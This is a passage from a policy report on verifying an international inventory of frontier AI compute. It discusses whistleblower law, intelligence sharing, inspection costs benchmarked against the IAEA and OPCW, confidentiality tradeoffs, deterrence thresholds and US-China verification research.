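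The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if no law had been broken. It went to a Senate committee in May 2025, and two senators proposed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, also has a section against retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to go further and penalise companies for merely imposing gagging agreements, because these discourage employees who do not know that they are unenforceable. They also want a ban on companies taking back shares. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company, which later backed down.

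China appears to have no law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Its rules on generative AI let users report unlawful services to the authorities, and its Cybersecurity Law bars officials from disclosing who reported a threat. Both provisions cover reports made to the Chinese government. Telling a foreign or international body about a state project could count as leaking state secrets, which carries a long prison term.

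An American with access to a classified project would face a similar problem. The law protects reports to an inspector general or to Congress, but not to an international overseer. So the three jurisdictions give little or no protection to someone who reveals a government's secret project to an international body. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would change this by banning retaliation, cancelling gagging clauses and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, though asylum would help only those who could leave the country.

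Insiders have already revealed some unannounced AI work. In March 2018, people at Google told reporters that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, about six months after the work began. In November 2023, Reuters learned from two unnamed people about an OpenAI project called Q*, which led to the o1 model that the company released ten months later. Both leaks came from large, open workplaces at well-known companies. There seems to be no public case of an insider exposing a previously unknown frontier developer or large training site.

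### Intelligence in a shared list

Intelligence services may know more about undeclared projects than anyone else, but they often cannot reveal how they know. If a service reports that a certain hall contains 30,000 chips, the owner may be able to work out which informer or intercepted call was the source. Under the third-party rule, a common arrangement, anyone who receives intelligence needs the original service's permission to pass it on. The inventory's keepers might therefore have to list a project without showing other members the evidence, or without having seen it themselves.

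Those members have reason to be sceptical. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has an undeclared project, and a foreign service then says that it does. If the service would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 30% when it was false, the state should raise its estimate to 43%. A state that distrusts the service might put the false-alarm rate at 60%, in which case it should raise its estimate only to 27%.

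The best-known failure came in February 2003, when the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The main source was an Iraqi defector whom German intelligence had questioned, and his story was false. Intelligence services share reports, so several governments can make the same accusation based on one person's account. Evidence that others can examine is more persuasive. In 1993 the United States showed the International Atomic Energy Agency's board satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the board backed the agency's demand for access.

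The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An American tip about a Chinese site would therefore reach Beijing, and so would a report from a Chinese engineer. The draft protects whistleblowers' identities, but the details of a report could easily reveal who wrote it. Inspecting a suspected site would also require the consent of every member of the treaty's council, initially the United States and China, so the accused state could block the inspection.

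A more workable arrangement would be for the overseer to keep suspected projects in a separate, confidential file and use each tip to decide where to look for evidence it can share, such as commercial satellite images, customs records or a supplier's invoices. The project would move to the inventory once that evidence was good enough. Chips in an existing factory hall may leave no such evidence, in which case the overseer could not prove or publish the accusation.

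## What a more complete inventory would cost

An overseer could probably inspect the world's largest AI data centres every month for less than nuclear inspections cost today. Searching one large country for small undeclared sites could cost several times what nuclear inspections cost worldwide. Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because every extra check shows inspectors more of what companies and armies want to keep secret.

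### What existing inspectorates spend

The IAEA has €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of its operating budget (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). The OPCW budgeted €33.2 million for verification in the same year, out of a total of €82.9 million (OPCW, 2025).

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Verification budget, 2026 | €171.4 million | €33.2 million |
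| Inspections a year | nearly 3,000 in the field (2025) | 210 at industrial sites (planned for 2026) |
| Budget per inspection | about €57,000 | about €158,000 |

In 2024 the IAEA inspected more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, so it spends about €132,000 a year on each.

These averages cover much more than the visits. In 2025 the IAEA also acquired more than 2,800 satellite images, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The OPCW's average overstates the price of an industry inspection because the same budget pays for its work on weapons. Its plans for 2027 give a better idea of what one more visit costs. It plans to carry out 31 more industry inspections than in 2026 and spend about €960,000 more on verification, or about €31,000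 per extra inspection. That is a fifth of the average, although savings elsewhere in the budget may hide part of the cost.

The IAEA has few inspectors in the field at any one time. They spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to NEI Magazine, so about 38 of them were on site on an average day. If an inspector can manage 70 such days a year and spends the rest of the time on travel, training and reports, the job takes about 200 inspectors. Each day at a site costs the agency about €12,200, including laboratories, equipment and analysts at headquarters.

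Inspection plans also depend on what member states are willing to pay. In its statement on the *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India complained that the OPCW planned only 210 industry inspections for 2026, compared with 241 each year before the pandemic. The IAEA's members would not let its budget rise with prices, which cost the agency €51 million over two years. Some members also pay late, and an EU statement on the agency's 2025 accounts put unpaid dues at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for the year.

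The United States and China are responsible for 45% of the IAEA's budget and have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. An AI overseer funded the same way would get much of its money from the two countries with the most to declare, and either could weaken it by paying late. A fee on chips would avoid this dependence. A fee of €5 a year per H100-equivalent would be trivial next to the price of a chip, and 50 million H100-equivalents would bring in €250 million, more than the IAEA spends on verification.

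### From large data centres to small sites

The unit costs of nuclear inspections give a very rough estimate for AI. Monthly visits to 100 large data centres, about as many as Epoch AI lists, would cost about €68 million a year. Keeping one inspector at each site every day would cost about €445 million a year, roughly the IAEA's whole regular budget. Even the higher figure is small for the industry. A site with 100,000 H100s holds about $3 billion of chips, and a daily inspector there would cost less than 0.2% of that a year. This supports Baker's view that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

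The cost rises quickly as the overseer looks for smaller projects. The table uses the IAEA's average of €57,000 a visit and, for comparison, a tenth of that. The lower figure may be more realistic for a local inspector who only has to check an ordinary building for servers. The last three rows cover only the United States. They use Parshall's method for networks of 16-chip sites, with a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years.

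| What inspectors cover | Visits a year | At €57,000 a visit | At €5,700 a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 large AI sites, monthly | 1,200 | €68 million | €7 million |
| Data centres of about 10 MW or more, worldwide, once a year | 335 to 1,325 | €19 to €76 million | €2 to €8 million |
| Data centres of about 1 MW or more, worldwide, once a year | 1,325 to 30,000 | €76 million to €1.7 billion | €8 to €170 million |
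| Hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, United States | 2,649 | €150 million | €15 million |
| Hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, United States | 24,112 | €1.4 billion | €140 million |
| Hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, United States | 91,000 to 112,000 | €5.2 to €6.4 billion | €520 to €640 million |

These figures would be larger without random sampling. At the higher price, one visit to each of the 943,000 American commercial buildings that Parshall counts above 25 kW would cost about €54 billion.

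Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP makes the American search about nine times as expensive. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the overseer will need roughly nine times the budget after two years to keep searching for models with that capability. An inspectorate could not grow that fast if its members refuse even to raise its budget with inflation.

The estimate could be too high, because counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium, or too low, because people who understand AI clusters earn much more than most international civil servants. The table also leaves out what owners would spend on hosting inspectors and installing any required monitoring equipment.

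False alarms add to the cost. Suppose an overseer screens 30,000 data centres, three of which house hidden projects, and flags those three along with 1% of the others. Visiting the roughly 303 flagged sites would cost €17 million, and only about one in a hundred would have a hidden project. The money is manageable, but about 300 blameless owners would have had foreign inspectors in their buildings, and their governments may cooperate less the next time.

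### What inspectors would learn besides the count

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why arms control is rare. States need to be open enough for rivals to check their compliance, but the same access can reveal weaknesses the rivals could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. A missile silo has one purpose and is visible by satellite, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may also learn a company's commercial secrets.

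An AI cluster is somewhere in between. It is large and visible, but the same chips may serve customers, train a model and analyse intelligence. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, says a monitor checking a training run might also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work and how a laboratory organises its training.

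Routine records can also reveal sensitive information. Monthly totals may show how often a developer starts a new experiment, and a list of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine such records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications. It could also store the records and analyse them later with better AI, so the owner has to consider what the data might reveal in five years.

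Making an inventory requires less information than enforcing a limit on training. Inspectors can count servers without learning how a model works or seeing its weights. But an inspector inside the building could steal the weights or plant a device. For a company whose main asset is one model, even a small chance of this could mean an expected loss greater than the full cost of inspections.

Military sites are even harder to inventory. If an entry lists a defence ministry's 40,000 chips at a named base, a rival can learn roughly how much the ministry is investing and where to strike. The strikes on Iran's declared nuclear plants give governments reason to take that danger seriously. Leaving military sites off the inventory would avoid these risks, but it would also let a government hide any project by moving it onto a base.

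The list would also attract spies. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked near its headquarters. The OPCW's members created a special fund for cybersecurity that November and are adding about €1.75 million to it in 2026, partly for physical security. A list of every frontier AI project would probably be worth more to a spy than most of what the OPCW holds.

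The people who keep the inventory would also gain considerable power. They would know every developer's plans and could pass them to their home governments or use them to trade shares. They could also send inspectors to some countries more readily than others. Daley imagines a secretariat, jointly controlled by the United States and China, that would receive only narrowly specified records. Joint control reduces the risk that one government captures the secretariat, but it can give each government a way to stop an inspection it dislikes.

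### Proposed remedies and their limits

Managed access, which lets an owner close off some rooms, works well for counting chips in a known hall but less well for finding undeclared chips, which could be in a closed room. One compromise is to let inspectors measure the power and cooling that go into a closed room without letting them inside, since a draw of 3 MW would rule out ordinary storage.

Confidential filing keeps the list from the public and other members. The IAEA relies on it, and most developers would probably insist on it. But it also removes a useful check, because a government that knows about an undeclared site in another country cannot report the omission unless it can see the list.

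A state could also declare how many chips and sites it has without saying where they are, for example two million H100-equivalents at 45 sites. The overseer could compare the chip total with a chip ledger and ask about any shortfall, and there would be no list of targets to steal. However, nobody could visit the sites to check that the chips were there.

Encryption allows a compromise between the last two options. A state could hand over a list in which each site is encrypted with a separate key, then unlock the entries that the overseer picks at random. It could not quietly change the list afterwards. If a satellite later found a large data centre, the state would have to unlock a matching entry or admit that it had left the site out. Other governments could test the list without reading all of it, if they had their own means of finding sites.

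More ambitious methods use privacy-preserving computation. An article in Lawfare describes how one party runs agreed code on its private data and gives the other party only the result, with proof that it used the right code and data. A developer might use this method to prove that its training records add up to less than 10^25 FLOP without showing the records. This is a strong tool for checking correctness, but it cannot show that the developer has no other records.

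In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the underlying conflict the transparency-security tradeoff. They are fairly optimistic about it, even though they assume that distributed training will work well, training methods will improve quickly and armies will use AI for sensitive work. They conclude that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and send its data to a separate facility that both sides had checked, where computers would test compliance without exposing secrets. The scheme would cover only data centres whose locations were already known.

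Daley would require designers to show that each monitoring channel reveals the fact being checked and as little else as possible. Designers would also test what leaks when a rival asks many questions and combines the answers, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and let the inspected party audit how others handled it. Researchers have reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but nobody knows whether these protections would work against a determined state. They also can't stop an intelligence service from getting information elsewhere.

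### How much certainty is enough

No search will find every hidden project, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. One approach is to ask what detection probability would make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a government gains G if its project stays hidden, and loses L if the overseer catches it in time to stop it. If the detection probability is p, the government can expect:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

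Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which happens when:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain is worth four times the penalty, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Doubling the penalty lowers it to 67%, so tougher sanctions can partly make up for weaker inspections.

The next table combines this with the cost of random visits, at €57,000 each. It uses the American search for a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 130 sites with 16 chips each.

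| Gain compared with penalty | Detection probability needed | Visits over two years | Cost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1,250 | €70 million |
| 4 times | 80% | 2,900 | €170 million |
| 19 times | 95% | 5,400 | €310 million |
| 99 times | 99% | 8,300 | €470 million |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 12,500 | €710 million |

The estimate that a 99% chance of detection costs less than three times as much as an 80% chance assumes that every hidden site is among the buildings inspectors might visit. If there is a 10% chance that the whole network is somewhere else, such as on closed military bases, no number of visits can raise the detection probability above 90%. That is enough to deter a government that values the prize at up to nine times the penalty, but spending more on the same kind of inspection would not deter one that values it more highly.

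Many people in the field think the gain from cheating could be much larger. A government that expects the first superintelligent AI to bring lasting dominance may value it at hundreds or thousands of times any sanction, which pushes the required probability of detection towards 100%. Suspecting a rival of cheating also raises the required probability, because a government then has the harm of coming second to avoid as well. Daley doubts that a country with a lead it considers decisive would accept monitoring, since this would warn its rival and reduce the lead.

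Late detection can make deterrence impossible. If the overseer discovers the project only after training ends and the developer has copied the model, the government incurs the penalty but keeps the gain. Cheating is then worthwhile unless the probability of discovery times the penalty (p × L) exceeds the gain (G). If the gain is four times the penalty, even certain eventual discovery is not enough to deter cheating.

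The formula is crude because it treats a government as a single decision-maker weighing the odds, when ministers may disagree and few of them will have an estimate of p. It also depends on the government's beliefs about how good the inspections are, which may be wrong. Still, it suggests that an inventory meant only to inform needs less certainty than one used to enforce a ban. If declared projects may continue, a government gains little except secrecy by hiding one, and a detection probability of 50% or 60% might be enough. Once the same list supports a cap on training, hiding a project becomes far more valuable, and the same inspections could stop being adequate.

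### Three inspections or seven

Governments have disagreed before about how much uncertainty to accept when verifying a treaty. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on site each year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and they also disagreed about other things, including how inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

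Suppose 100 unexplained tremors occur in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random. Three inspections have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven have a 53% chance. If there is only one secret test, the chances are 3% and 7%. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but neither quota came close to guaranteeing that they would find a test. As Daley argues, each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, weighed against how much spying it would allow.

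Technical facts mattered in those talks, but each side could use them to support its position. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a big enough underground cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed how well this might work under favourable assumptions, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity unnoticed. A debate over AI thresholds could easily go the same way. One side would point to a distributed network that nobody can rule out, and the other to the cost and risk of building it.

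Daley worries that the disputes worsen each other. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and domestic opponents cite the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. Better AI analysis can add to the problem because it helps inspectors learn secrets as well as find violations. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who funds the tests, and let independent teams repeat them. These steps would make it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement came close, though they would not settle how much doubt is acceptable.

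Joint testing has worked before, though slowly. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. At the current pace of AI, an inventory developed that slowly would be out of date long before it was ready.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the question together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues argue that verification could give both countries more confidence in shared safety commitments and so allow them to cooperate on more. They want governments to turn broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check. For an inventory, one such claim might be that a country has declared every site with more than 20,000 H100-equivalents.

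Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches, but they present none of them as ready for the two governments to adopt. Some mechanisms are much more mature than others, and they think finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. This modest position is probably realistic while the two governments have yet to explain how their alert line will work.

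Research may be the easiest place to start. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification well suited to joint work between rivals. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers called on the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. It is testing a system that records a cluster's network traffic and repeats some of the computations to check whether they match what the owner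 reported. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to fool, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes.

According to Amodo, such tools could prove, for example, that a cluster is only running models and not training them, or that a training run follows agreed code and data, without revealing model weights or customer data. All of these examples concern computers that inspectors already know about. If governments fund only this kind of research, they will get much better at checking declared sites but hardly any better at finding undeclared ones.
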